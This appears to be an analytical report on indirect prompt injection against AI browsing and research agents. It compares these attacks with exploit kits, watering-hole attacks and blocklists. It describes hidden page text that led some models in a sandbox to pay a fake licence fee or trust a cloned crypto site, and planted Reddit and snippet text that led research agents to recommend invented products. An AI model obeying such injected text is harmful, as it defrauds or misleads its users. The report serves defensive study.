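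*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a post by Sewani dated 22 April, covers ten live pages examined by another security company, Forcepoint. Some contain text meant to make an agent reveal secret keys, open a site's administration page or delete files. Others are much milder. One has instructions for AI summarizers to credit the site's author and repeat the word "cows", and another includes a fallback request for a poem about corn.

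In July, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two campaigns that look more like organised fraud. The first used a fake documentation page for a Python library. Its operators filled the page with search terms so it would rank highly when developers or their agents looked for the library. Hidden text presented a $3 licence fee as the normal way to fix an error and gave links for paying by card or cryptocurrency. People who opened the page saw the same payment options, so the scam could defraud them too.

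The company built an agent with browsing and payment tools and no spending limit, then ran it with 26 models in a sealed test environment with no real money. The agent made the payment with four of the models: two of Meta's older Llama models and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is 15 percent of the models, which is a different measure from a compliance rate over many trials.

The second campaign copied DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to tell models to treat the copy as the official site. Zscaler asked the same 26 models which addresses were trustworthy. None was fooled when the genuine site was among the pages supplied. GPT-5.4 accepted the copy when it appeared with other sources but not the genuine site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page. Having the genuine site for comparison seems to have helped the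 models more than suspicion of the text itself.

The companies' lists also overlap. The PayPal request is in both Unit 42's and Sewani's examples, and the site selling running shoes is in both Unit 42's and Zscaler's. Adding up the cases in separate reports would therefore overcount known attacks.

### Claims that go beyond the evidence

Security companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, and their wording often suggests more success than they observed. Unit 42 wrote that injection was "being actively weaponized", but said in the same article that it knew of no confirmed success against an advertising checker in real use. It also graded severity by what the attacker wanted, so a one-line instruction to delete a database counts as "critical" even if no agent that reads it could carry it out.

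Sewani goes further and concludes that in all ten cases "a real-world action executes". The evidence consists of the pages and their source code, and includes no example of an agent carrying out the instructions. Forcepoint later called the same ten texts "working attacks". Zscaler described its sandbox results as "measurable real-world impact", although the money was not real and the company had chosen to remove spending limits.

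Others exaggerated some of these claims when repeating them. An AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), states that the two campaigns led to financial losses, which Zscaler's report does not establish. AI News (2026) said Google's researchers had warned that public pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents", but Google had found mostly experiments and pranks and had reported no hijacked agents.

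Good evidence shows that people publish hostile instructions for AI systems, and good laboratory evidence shows that some models obey them, but neither shows that an ordinary user has lost anything. Much of the exaggeration of the threat comes from treating a page that contains an attack as a successful attack.

### The record of actual harm

News reports up to autumn 2026 do not appear to include a confirmed case in which a browsing agent obeyed a poisoned page in the wild and its user lost money or data. This finding excludes attacks on coding assistants and attacks through social media, and records for November and December are still sparse.

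The closest candidate is the payment scam in Zscaler's report. The cryptocurrency wallet named on the page had received money, possibly from agents, but Zscaler found that the payments were larger than the sum the page requested and thought they may have come from earlier attacks. SC Media reported that none of them matched the requested amount. The wallet's record doesn't rule out victims either, because it would not show card payments.

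Also that summer, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described four research teams that had broken AI agents in four ways within ten days. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to target agents. Their interest is a reason to expect losses, but it doesn't show that any have occurred.

The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Someone whose agent recommends the wrong product may never learn that a page influenced it, and a charge of a few dollars can easily go unnoticed. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the scammers in the payment case may have kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within an agent's spending limit. Researchers could count the computers infected by Mebroot because the malware contacted a server they could monitor, but an agent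 that obeys an injection may leave no comparable trace.

### A million random pages

Khodayari and colleagues found 9,676 poisoned pages among 1.2 billion. As a rough estimate, an agent that opened a million pages at random from the same archive would encounter about 8.

Multiplying by the compliance rate gives the average number of injections the agent would obey. That number is about 0.65 at the highest rate (8 percent, for small models reading plain text), 0.13 at the average rate (1.6 percent), and 0.05 at the rate for closed models (0.6 percent). In every case, the agent would probably finish its million pages without obeying any injections. At the lowest rate, it would obey an average of one per 20 million pages or so.

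Even a very low rate can produce many incidents when enough agents are browsing. If the world's agents together opened a billion such pages in a day, a number chosen only for illustration, they would encounter about 8,000 poisoned pages and obey between 50 and 650 of them.

### Why the estimate may mislead

An agent's exposure to poisoned pages depends on its task, because it follows search results and links related to that task rather than opening pages at random. Khodayari and colleagues found that injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains and much more common beyond the first 100,000. An agent that stays on large, well-known sites should encounter fewer injections than the web-wide average. Job listings and shopping sites, where a user might well send an agent, had higher rates even among some popular domains. An agent searching for the library in the Zscaler case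 could encounter a poisoned page on its first attempt, whatever the average for the web.

Google's 2008 study of drive-by downloads dealt with this problem by also measuring how many search queries returned at least one malicious URL, which was about 1.3 percent. The same measurement for the searches that agents make would be far more informative than the figure of 8 in a million.

The count is also a lower bound. The search could miss injections in languages other than English, text inside images, unfamiliar wordings and pages that show their instructions only to agents. It found little of what people see after logging in, where agents handle much of their users' private business. Many of the search phrases were explicit commands to abandon a task, which may partly explain why 99 percent of the injections found were of that kind. An injection that relies on deception, such as presenting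 a payment as a routine step, may contain none of the phrases.

Multiplying the two rates introduces another error. The 100 test injections were all different, whereas a few wordings account for most of the poisoned pages on the web. The estimate is too high if models obey those common wordings less often than the test injections, and too low if they obey them more often. The test injections were also mostly crude. Four models made payments in Zscaler's sandbox, which suggests that an attacker who designs a page around one task and includes a payment link may succeed much more often.

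However, most injections would do little damage even if obeyed. The usual result would be a summary full of random numbers, an unwanted advertisement or a refusal to discuss the page. Injections designed to steal data appeared on 10 pages in the entire collection. Even if all 10 came from Common Crawl, an agent choosing pages at random would encounter one in every 120 million pages, and the theft could succeed only if the agent obeyed the text and had something worth stealing.

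## Exploit kits and the reuse of attacks

Many criminals who spread malware through drive-by downloads bought or rented exploit kits instead of writing their own exploits. An exploit kit is packaged software that picks a suitable exploit for each visitor and delivers it. Kits let people with little technical skill attack thousands of computers. If a similar trade developed around poisoned pages, dangerous injections, which are now rare, might become more common.

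### What a kit contains

An exploit targets one flaw, such as the 2006 flaw in Microsoft Data Access Components. An exploit kit combines several exploits with a program that chooses among them. The kit's customer supplies the malware, and the kit installs it once an exploit works. The same kit can therefore deliver a password stealer for one customer and a fake antivirus program for another.

The customer puts the kit on a web server and sends browsers there, usually through redirects from hacked sites. The kit checks each visitor's operating system, browser and plug-ins, then sends an exploit that fits.

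In *Exploit kit explosion*, Davis (2010) compared about two dozen kits and found that the average one exploited eight vulnerabilities, while the most comprehensive exploited between 11 and 17. The Data Access Components flaw was still the most common of the older flaws four years after its discovery, because some people still used unpatched copies of Internet Explorer 6. Kit authors kept their exploits from one another but competed to keep up, and several leading kits added an attack on a Java flaw within 30 days of its first appearance in a rival kit.

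Kits also had features for avoiding security researchers. Some recorded visitors' internet addresses and redirected returning visitors to a harmless site such as Google. Security researchers call this cloaking, which means serving different versions of a page to different visitors, including scanners. The CRiMEPACK kit monitored eight services that list dangerous sites, including Google's Safe Browsing, and alerted its users when their sites were listed.

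### Authors, traffic sellers and buyers

*Manufacturing Compromise*, by Grier, Ballard and colleagues, described the trade in exploit kits in 2012, when it was near its height. Some kit developers sold licences. A licence to use the Phoenix kit on one domain cost $400 in November 2009, and later versions started at $2,200. Blackhole's developer rented out servers with the kit already installed, for $50 an hour or up to $500 a month. The rent covered domain registration and new exploits, so customers only had to supply visitors and malware.

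Attackers could also buy visitors. A service called SellMeYourTraffic paid website owners $0.80 to $3 per thousand visits and redirected those visits to Blackhole servers, without telling the owners how it would use them. Traffbiz, a Russian service, paid $1.60 per thousand visits from Russia. Its banner sent Russian visitors to a Blackhole server and showed everyone else an ordinary advertisement. For a fee, services of this kind installed a client's program on other people's computers.

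This was attractive because each infection cost so little. Screenshots of Blackhole's control panel, which are anecdotal evidence, show success rates of 9 to 14 percent. At 10 percent, a thousand visits bought for $3 would produce about a hundred infections, at 3 cents each before the cost of the kit. Davis gives a rate of about 20 percent for an up-to-date kit with well-chosen visitors. The rate depended heavily on which visitors a customer attracted, so the two figures don't show a decline between 2010 and 2012.

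Some buyers resold what they had bought by installing a dropper, a program that fetches and runs whatever malware other criminals have paid to distribute. One dropper, ZeroAccess, accounted for 35 percent of the estimated traffic to the exploit domains in the study.

### How much of the trade used kits

Grier and colleagues worked from about 77,000 malicious URLs that Google had found in spring 2012. They also collected malware directly from Blackhole and Phoenix servers, which brought the total to more than 10,000 different programs. They ran the programs on isolated Windows XP machines and grouped them by behaviour, such as the domains they contacted, the files they changed and how the screen looked afterwards. Analysts then matched the groups to known malware. The drive-by downloads delivered 32 malware families.

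The researchers identified the kits by the format of their web addresses. Every Blackhole customer ran the same software, so the addresses followed one pattern whatever the domain. Blackhole was behind 29 percent of the malicious URLs, more than twice the share of the next most common kit, Incognito.

That figure may understate the role of kits. About half of the landing domains led straight to a program file, and the researchers couldn't tell whether a kit was involved. Blackhole accounted for well over half of the landing domains that they could trace to a kit. The paper's summary, however, overstates the role of kits. It attributes 92 percent of the URLs to nine kits, but that share appears to include the direct links to program files.

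The domains that hosted exploits were short-lived, with a median of 2.5 hours between the first and last successful lookup. The median for landing domains was 44 days, in records that covered at most 60 days. Landing domains lasted longer because many were hacked legitimate sites. Attackers could abandon an exploit domain within hours and point the same hacked sites at a new one. The lookup records came mainly from one American internet provider, so a domain that seemed inactive may still have had visitors elsewhere.

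Safe Browsing had trouble keeping up with this turnover. It directly listed only 22 percent of the exploit domains, and these tended to be the longer-lived ones. The median domain in this group received traffic for 17 hours before Google listed it and for another 11 hours afterwards. Google found the other exploit domains through the landing pages that led to them, so Grier and colleagues recommended concentrating on landing pages. A poisoned page usually involves no second domain, since the text that attacks the agent is on the page itself. The archive records suggest that this text can stay there for months.

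### Why the mass market shrank

Russian police arrested Blackhole's author, who called himself Paunch, in October 2013. The kit stopped receiving new exploits, and its customers moved to competing kits. One of these, Angler, became the market leader. Grier and colleagues had warned that many other kits could replace any one that disappeared.

Angler vanished in June 2016, soon after Russian police arrested about 50 people suspected of stealing money from banks with malware called Lurk. Security researchers later concluded that the Lurk group had also run Angler. Two other kits, Neutrino and RIG, took over many of Angler's customers for a while, but neither reached its scale.

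The arrests had similar immediate effects, so they don't explain why the market recovered after 2013 but not after 2016. A better explanation is that kits were running out of vulnerable visitors. Chrome was already updating itself silently in 2009, and other browsers gradually adopted automatic updates. Browser makers also began to block plug-ins or run them only after a click. Java, and later Flash, which had become the kits' main target, lost most of their value to attackers this way.

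The mass market for exploit kits had shrunk years before Adobe stopped supporting Flash at the end of 2020, so the end of support can't have caused the decline. Earlier restrictions on Flash probably mattered much more. After arrests brought down an old kit, updates and the loss of plug-ins seem to have determined whether a new one could thrive. The timing supports this account but doesn't prove it, because criminals could also switch to malicious email attachments, which needed no browser flaw.

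### Kits return on the iPhone

Exploit kits are spreading again, mostly among people with outdated iPhones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit with 23 exploits, arranged in five chains, for versions of Apple's iOS released between 2019 and 2023. A modern phone confines the browser, so an attacker needs a chain of exploits, with one to run code inside the browser, others to get out and another to take over the operating system.

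Google first captured parts of the Coruna exploit kit in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it against selected targets. That summer, suspected Russian spies placed it on hacked Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on many fake finance sites, where it attacked vulnerable iPhones regardless of location. Google recognised the kit each time because the underlying JavaScript was the same.

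Google did not know how Coruna had changed hands, but suspected a market in second-hand exploits. *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reports a link between Coruna and a former defence contractor executive who pleaded guilty to stealing and selling exploits. It also reports that criminals used Coruna to steal cryptocurrency from more than 42,000 devices.

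A second set of iPhone exploits, DarkSword, spread in a similar way. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026), several surveillance companies and suspected state groups had been using it since at least November 2025. The code then leaked, and Antipov (2026) reported in August, in *Код взлома айфонов, случайно попавший на GitHub*, that seven or eight independent groups were using it.

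The old division of labour has also returned. Roshan and Stein (2026), in *MoldyRoost*, describe a group that writes no kits but specialises in buying advertisements to spread them. They linked more than 480 advertising domains to the group between May and November 2026. When someone taps an advertisement, the group's software checks the phone's iOS version and selects one of up to four kits. For each stolen cryptocurrency wallet, the group records which campaign brought in the victim. Two of the four kits are Coruna and DarkSword. There is less evidence about the other two because the leaked code that Roshan and Stein examined lacked key files for both.

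The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026) describes traffic sellers who acquire expired domains that once belonged to analytics and advertising services. Many websites still load code from these domains, so the new owners can redirect the sites' visitors and sell that traffic to other criminals, some of whom deliver Coruna and DarkSword. Sites that used a free visitor counter faced the same risk when the counter turned malicious in 2006.

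The security company iVerify found 1.07 spyware infections per 1,000 scans by consumers, and attributed about 75 percent of its detections to criminals using one of the two kits. People who choose to scan their phones are not a random sample, and iVerify sells phone security, so the rate may not apply to iPhone owners in general. The share attributed to criminals is still good evidence that these tools are no longer used only for espionage.

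So kits have returned, though the published evidence shows leaks and resale rather than monthly rental like Blackhole's. Their return fits the explanation for the earlier decline. Coruna doesn't work on the latest version of iOS, and Apple fixed one of the main browser flaws it exploits in January 2024. Criminals were still exploiting that flaw almost two years later because enough people had not installed the fix. On 30 November 2026, WhatsApp announced that it would require users with vulnerable versions of iOS to update, and The Hacker News thought Coruna and DarkSword were the likely reason.

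### Whether anything similar exists for agents

People who write injections reuse them. A few wordings account for most of the poisoned pages that Khodayari and colleagues found, and some promotional texts appear to come from search-optimization software. The free tool for adding "Summarize with AI" buttons is probably the closest known equivalent of an exploit kit, since it lets a website owner try to influence an assistant without knowing how to write the prompt. But its users are businesses looking for publicity. Underhill's report that criminals are developing tools to target agents is more worrying, but it is not evidence of an established trade.

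The most elaborate example on a single page is a scam that Unit 42 reported in December 2025. The page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented reader comments. It also contained 24 injection attempts aimed at the automated systems that advertising companies use to reject fraudulent ads. Hidden text falsely stated that a compliance team had already approved the ad. Unit 42 knew of no earlier real case of this kind and no confirmed success.

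The page is a little like an exploit kit because it contains many attempts. But a kit examines the visitor and chooses an exploit, whereas this page showed all its attempts to any system that read it. Its target was also an advertising company's checker, not a browsing agent working for a user. A successful attempt could still have affected users and their agents indirectly, by letting a fraudulent advertisement appear on reputable sites.

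Most other known injections are even less tailored. They are fixed texts that address AI systems in general, and many are aimed at scrapers. The fake documentation page in Zscaler's report was more specific, but it was tailored to a task, looking for a software library, rather than to a particular model. Tailored pages may also be harder for researchers to find.

There is also no documented rental market for injections, with published prices, subscriptions or buyers of hijacked agents. This may be partly because crude injections are easy to write. Blackhole's customers paid because finding a browser flaw and writing a reliable exploit took rare skill, and because each fix made part of the kit obsolete. Anyone can write a sentence asking a model for random numbers, or copy one from another page. There would be more to sell if only a few people could write injections that reliably worked against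 current models. The low compliance rates suggest that reliable injections are harder to write, but they are not evidence that anyone is selling them.

Copying also makes attacks easier to recognise. A search for known phrases can find copied injections on any site, much as Blackhole's address format revealed it on unfamiliar domains.

### Many agents, few models

A few companies provide the models behind most browsing agents. Security researchers call this kind of dependence a monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop, which one disease can destroy. They raised the same concern about Windows in the early 2000s. An injection that works on a popular model could work on every product built on it. An attacker would then have little need for an exploit kit, because the same text would work on most visiting agents.

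Models have responded less uniformly in tests so far than the argument implies. Only a few of the models in Zscaler's sandbox made the payment, although all faced the same scam. Compliance also varies with the format in which the harness gives a model the page. A software exploit is usually more predictable, because computers with the same vulnerable software have the same error in the same place.

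These differences reduce the risk but don't remove it. An attacker who reaches enough agents doesn't need a text that works every time, and Blackhole was profitable with a success rate of around one visitor in ten. If half of all agents ran on one model, an injection that worked on that model only occasionally would still affect many people.

The usual reply is that a monoculture also helps defenders. Most agents use a model hosted on the provider's own servers, so the provider can update the model and protect every product that uses the new version, without waiting for users to install anything. Coruna's victims had phones that lacked fixes Apple had already released, and a centrally hosted model need not leave users without released fixes in this way.

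This is an advantage over the browsers of 2009, but its value depends on the quality of the update. Unlike Apple's fix, training a model to resist injections only lowers their chance of success. An update can also make a model worse at resisting some attacks, which makes every agent that depends on it more vulnerable at the same time.

Central updates also don't reach some agents. Businesses sometimes keep using an older version of a model because a new one might disrupt their software, and some people run models on their own computers. Meta, for example, offers its Llama models as downloads, including the older ones that made the payment in Zscaler's sandbox. It cannot update the copies that people have already installed.

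## Watering-hole attacks on the pages a chosen group reads

A watering-hole attack targets particular people, such as the staff of defence contractors, by compromising a website they visit. Exploit kit customers, by contrast, mostly wanted a lot of visitors and cared little who they were. Browsing agents with similar tasks may read the same pages, which would let an attacker choose victims by task rather than by profession.

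### How the choice of site defines the attack

In *The Elderwood Project*, a 2012 study of an espionage group published by the security company Symantec, O'Gorman and McDonald described the method. The name "watering hole" refers to a predator that waits where its prey must eventually come to drink. The espionage group twice used the website of Amnesty International Hong Kong, whose visitors were probably interested in human rights there.

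Technically, this was a drive-by download, but a watering-hole attack differs from others in how the attacker picks the site. Criminals who want many victims break into any site with a suitable flaw, whereas a watering-hole attacker has to find a way into a particular one. O'Gorman and McDonald note that attackers may break in months before they use the site and check now and then that they still have access.

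Spear phishing also targets chosen people, but the attacker contacts them, usually with an email that carries a malicious attachment or link. In a watering-hole attack, the victims visit the site unprompted. This is somewhat less precise, because the site may also infect people the attacker isn't interested in. O'Gorman and McDonald point out that the group therefore had far more stolen information to sort through.

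The definition depends on the attacker's reasons, so examining the hacked page alone may not show whether an attack qualifies. *Catching Predators at Watering Holes* (Alrwais, Yuan and colleagues, 2016), the first systematic study of these attacks, mentions a site for iPhone developers that attackers compromised twice, only once as a watering hole.

### Three campaigns

The VOHO campaign ran from 25 June to 18 July 2012. *Hidden Lynx* (Doherty, Gegeny and colleagues, 2013) reports that the attackers targeted organisations in the Boston area and in certain industries by compromising ten websites that their targets were likely to visit. Krebs on Security (2012) identified several of these sites, including those of a Massachusetts bank, a Maryland county and Radio Free Europe. The compromised sites silently redirected visitors to a hacked website about curling in Toronto, which hosted the exploits.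 The security company RSA, which made the campaign public, counted 32,160 computers from 731 organisations that reached the exploit server. Of those computers, 3,934 (12 percent) downloaded the exploit files.

The attackers took care to keep their access. They stopped when Microsoft fixed the flaw they were using and resumed six days later with an exploit for Java. They spread one piece of malware widely and reserved another for selected victims in the defence industry.

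Early in 2019, Google found a small group of hacked websites that attacked iPhones. Beer (2019), of Google's Project Zero, which looks for unknown software flaws, estimated that the sites had thousands of visitors a week. The sites tried to infect every visiting iPhone with a program that could copy private messages and photos and report the phone's location. The range of iOS versions they could attack suggested that the attackers had spent at least two years targeting "certain communities". Beer did not name the communities, but Schneier on Security's *Massive iPhone Hack Targets Uyghurs* names the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from western China. Beer calls the attack indiscriminate because it did not distinguish between visitors, but the attackers had already selected their victims by choosing which sites to hack.

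The Hacker News (2025) reported in August that Amazon had disrupted an operation by APT29, a group linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service. AWS's *Amazon disrupts watering hole campaign by Russia’s APT29* explains that code on compromised websites redirected about 10 percent of visitors, chosen at random, to fake security checks. The attackers then tried to trick those visitors into giving an attacker's device access to their Microsoft accounts. Amazon found the operation by looking for domains that resembled APT29's earlier infrastructure.

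Amazon calls this a watering-hole campaign but also describes it as "opportunistic", and doesn't name a group that the attackers wanted to reach, so it is a borderline case. APT29 is better known for targeted attacks, but this one was untargeted unless APT29 chose the sites for their readers.

### Why mass defences missed these attacks

Watering holes are hard to study because so few are known. Alrwais and colleagues counted only 29 public cases by 2016. To find more, they recorded which outside addresses and files a website normally loads and flagged sudden changes. They applied this method to archived copies of about 61,000 sites that one company's staff had visited, covering 2010 to 2015. They sent 30 suspicious cases to an industry partner, which within three months confirmed 17 new watering holes, some of which had been active for years.

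The usual explanation for such long lifetimes is that watering holes have few victims, use trusted sites and attack only some visitors. Not every watering hole has few victims, since VOHO reached thousands of computers in less than a month. But it was also public within weeks, which suggests that having many victims does make an attack easier to notice.

A company can't simply block the trusted sites its staff need. At the company in the 2016 study, staff had visited about 120,000 sites at least ten times each in eight months, too many to inspect closely. Attackers also stored exploits on other hacked but legitimate sites, such as the curling site, which wouldn't normally be on a blocklist until someone discovered the attack.

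Selective delivery hides an attack from scanners as well as from most visitors. One watering hole that Alrwais and colleagues found attacked visitors from a computing centre in San Diego but not those from a university. Because of this cloaking, a scanner connecting from the wrong place would have seen a harmless page. APT29's code also set a cookie so that it wouldn't redirect the same person twice, which would have made it hard for a suspicious visitor to reproduce the redirect. But the iPhone campaign attacked every visitor and still seems to have lasted about two years, helped by flaws that Apple did not yet know about.

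### Similar questions lead agents to the same pages

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, Cornell Tech, 2026) examines whether an attacker can predict which pages an agent will read. Deep-research agents break a user's question into many web searches and write a report with sources. They don't click or buy anything for the user, so the danger is bad advice.

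The team chose 230 starting questions, had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rephrase each one ten times, and drew 11 topics at random from the results. These topics contained 176 questions and included cancelling an internet contract, choosing antivirus software and finding a Mexican restaurant. The team gave the questions to three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and recorded which pages the searches returned.

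Between 17 and 23 percent of the pages were on sites where the public can post, most often Reddit. For each system, at least 10 of the 11 topics had at least one such page that came up for multiple questions. OmniThink received the same YouTube page for 11 different questions comparing products. Co-STORM and STORM shared 37 recurring pages, so altering one of them could affect both systems.

Here the topic of the question determines who is targeted, as group membership does in a watering-hole attack. The comparison is imperfect, because a topic often reveals little about the person asking. Anyone might want to cancel an internet contract, while the visitors to a human rights organisation's website are a much narrower group.

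Among commercial systems, Gemini Deep Research took 12.1 percent of its citations from sites with public posts, while OpenAI Deep Research took only 0.4 percent, or three citations in 176 reports. Citations don't show everything a system reads, so these sites may make up a larger share of its reading.

### Planting a recommendation

The researchers carried out the attack without posting anything online. Their software intercepted the search results and added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business to a snippet, the short extract that a search engine shows with each result. For each system and topic, they altered the snippet of the public page that had come up most often.

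| System | Altered page came up | Report named the invention, if the page came up | Report named the invention, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

According to the paper's summary, 38 to 51 percent of reports cited the planted text. In the results, those figures are the share of reports that named the invention, counting only runs in which the altered page came up. Over all runs, the share was 22 to 37 percent. When the team altered three pages per topic instead of one, that share rose to 33 to 46 percent.

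The systems were more easily misled on some topics than on others. When the altered page came up, an invented alternative to a well-known roadside assistance service appeared in 45 to 100 percent of reports, depending on the system, while an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30 percent. The researchers suspect that models are more likely to treat an unknown cryptocurrency as dubious. For the two food supplement topics, the agents rarely or never received a page suitable for the researchers to alter.

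The headline of 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* is stronger than this evidence supports. A real comment would have to survive moderation and get into the search engine's index, neither of which the experiment tested. To match the main result, it would also have to appear in the snippet. The researchers chose their pages by watching the agents' searches, which an outsider can't do with a commercial product.

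A second test gave the agents whole Reddit threads rather than relying on snippets, and added about 130 words to the end of up to three threads. The invention appeared in 30 to 53 percent of reports when an altered thread came up, and in 18 to 31 percent overall. The end of a long thread is a poor position for an attacker, so this test may understate the risk in that respect.

The planted texts were false recommendations rather than injections, because they only corrupted the evidence for a question the user had asked. The altered pages are therefore not poisoned pages in the strict sense, and the percentages are not compliance rates.

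*Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) argues that a detector of instructions is ineffective against planted text that contains none. Some newer models also seem to be better at ignoring hidden instructions than hidden claims. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) measured how often three of them endorsed a planted claim, such as one about a supplement's benefits. Hidden instructions succeeded in at most 2.3 percent of trials. Hidden factual claims succeeded in up to 18.2 percent with Gemini 3 Flash in one setting, but rarely worked on DeepSeek V4 Flash or MiniMax M2.7. Some other methods in the study were much more effective, and average success across all methods ranged from 6 to 34 percent depending on the model and setting.

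### The defences that the Cornell team examined

The most direct defence was to block the agent from using eight large sites with public posts. This removes any text planted there, but it also removes the experience of real customers, and it doesn't cover smaller forums. According to the paper's summary, blocking makes reports worse, but in a test on Co-STORM the average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues argue that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes, so it may not capture the loss of first-hand advice.

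The team also considered using a language model to check each search result. Checking only the results from public-posting sites would add 7 to 11 percent to the number of model calls, and checking every result would add 33 to 61 percent. The team calculated these increases but did not test how many planted texts a model would detect.

An automatic check for unnatural wording can catch attacks that rely on garbled text, but it failed in this test because a language model had written the planted recommendations, and they were more fluent than genuine comments. The check would have removed genuine comments and kept the planted recommendations.

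The finished reports did not look suspicious either. Only a small part of a manipulated report had changed, so it resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on the same topic resembled one another.

### Reviews, documentation and internal pages

An attacker's review on a popular product's page could reach every shopping agent that considers the product. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) demonstrated an attack that could make an agent click something the attacker had chosen while the agent was still summarizing reviews. Claude in Chrome, Nanobrowser and Google's Antigravity were all vulnerable.

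Such a review is a watering hole only if the attacker picks the product because of who buys it. If the attacker wants any shopper's agent, the attack is untargeted, like a malicious advertisement on a busy site, however many people read the review. Even in a targeted attack, the attacker doesn't have to break into the shop's website, so "compromise" applies only in a loose sense.

Documentation for programmers has a narrower readership. The fake library page that Zscaler reported targeted these readers, but it was the attackers' own site. *A Whole New World* (2025) demonstrates an attacker-owned documentation site that recognises agents and shows them a different version from the one people see. Neither attack uses a site that developers already trust, as a watering-hole attack would.

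*Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) studies a closer match, AI agents that do security work and consult public write-ups of software flaws. An attacker with no access to the agent publishes a false write-up in advance on a site such as GitHub. Soon after a flaw becomes public, the agent may find little else to read because the software's maker has not yet published guidance or a fix. The attacker can then easily predict what the agent will read, and can also tell its user's profession from the topic.

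An internal company page has the most clearly defined readership. If an intruder altered one to mislead the staff's agents, the choice of page would fit the definition of a watering hole, but the purpose would usually differ. Attackers have used public watering holes to get into an organisation, and this intruder would already have some access. An attacker would not need that access if the page displayed text from outsiders, such as customers' support requests. However, sending harmful text to the company in a support request is closer to a malicious email than to passive exposure.

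### Whether anyone has targeted agents this way

People do plant text on public sites to influence AI answers. After an early version of the Cornell paper appeared, several online communities, including a Reddit forum about medical supplements, reported such material and changed their moderation. The researchers then ran 460 questions adapted from supplement forums through Co-STORM, again with simulated search results. The agent recommended an invented compound in 10 percent of its reports.

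The forums' reports describe promotion aimed at anyone who asks about a topic. The payment scam Zscaler reported targeted developers and their agents, but it used the attackers' own page. In neither case did an attacker compromise a trusted public site to reach the agents of a particular organisation or community. The published findings of Khodayari and colleagues, Google, Unit 42 and Forcepoint don't describe such an attack either.

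That is not enough to conclude that no such campaign has happened, or even that nobody has documented one. Broad searches for common phrases are a poor way to find an attack on a few chosen victims. For ordinary watering holes, a search based on a single company's browsing found 17 unreported cases when only 29 had been publicly reported.

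## Lists of dangerous addresses and lists of known ones

A blocklist is a shared list of addresses known to be dangerous, which a browser checks before it opens a page. The most widely used one comes from Safe Browsing, a Google service that finds dangerous pages and gives browsers their addresses. Google started the service in 2005 to stop phishing, in which a fake page, often posing as a bank's, tricks visitors into giving away passwords or other personal data, and added warnings about malware a year later.

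A harness could check a similar list before the model reads a page, which would protect even a model that obeys every injection. But someone would first have to find the poisoned page and decide to list it. OpenAI and Google also use a list in the opposite way, letting an agent open some addresses automatically only if a crawler has already found them on the public web.

### How a page gets onto the list

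Google looks for dangerous pages by crawling the web and collecting reports from users. Before listing a page, it tries to confirm that the content is harmful, as the 2008 study of drive-by downloads did with virtual machines.

According to Google's *Safe Browsing Advisory*, last updated in July 2025, the lists cover three main types of page: malware, unwanted software and social engineering. Social engineering includes phishing and other tricks, such as an advertisement that falsely says the visitor's software is out of date. The harmful part may be an image or advertisement that the page loads from elsewhere, so Google can list a page for something its operator didn't write.

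Google acknowledges that it misses some dangerous pages and lists some safe ones by mistake, and it accepts reports of both errors. The owner of a hacked site can clean it and ask for a review, and Google removes the warning if it finds nothing harmful.

### One lookup, step by step

Suppose someone uses Chrome to open the invented address shoes.example/sale/boots.html. If Chrome asked Google whether each address was on the list, Google would have a record of every page that person opened. Google's *Real Time Mode*, a specification for developers, describes a procedure that avoids this.

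Chrome first derives several forms of the address. In this example, they are the page itself, the folder shoes.example/sale/ and the whole site, shoes.example/, so Google can list one page, a folder or an entire site. Chrome then uses a standard formula to turn each form into a hash, a string of 32 bytes. The same text always produces the same hash, but the only practical way to recover the text from a hash is to guess.

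Chrome then looks for the three hashes in a downloaded list of sites that are probably harmless. If it finds one there, it checks only the copy of the blocklist stored on the device. It also consults its saved results from recent checks.

If Chrome still needs an answer, it shortens each hash to its first 4 bytes. There are about 4.3 billion possible 4-byte combinations and many more web addresses, so each shortened hash could stand for many different pages. Chrome encrypts the three shortened hashes and sends them to a server run by a separate company, Fastly. Fastly cannot read the hashes. It removes the user's internet address and forwards them to Google. Google's *Real-time, privacy-preserving URL protection* (2024) explains that Google therefore sees the shortened hashes without knowing who sent them.

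Google's server replies with every full hash on its list that begins with one of the three shortened hashes. Suppose it returns two. One belongs to a phishing page on an unrelated site, and Chrome ignores it because it doesn't match any of Chrome's three full hashes. The other matches the hash for shoes.example/sale/. Google has listed the whole folder, so Chrome shows a warning instead of the page about boots.

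Chrome adopted this real-time check as its standard method in March 2024. Until then, it relied on the copy on the device, which it updated every 30 to 60 minutes. According to Google, most unsafe sites by then existed for less than 10 minutes, so many disappeared before the next update. Chrome still uses the stored copy when requests to the server fail.

Google was also preparing to let pages load while the check was still running, to save people from waiting. A person is unlikely to type a password before the check finishes, but an agent could already have passed the page's text to its model. A harness that uses the list would have to wait for the result before passing the text on.

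### How well the lists stop phishing

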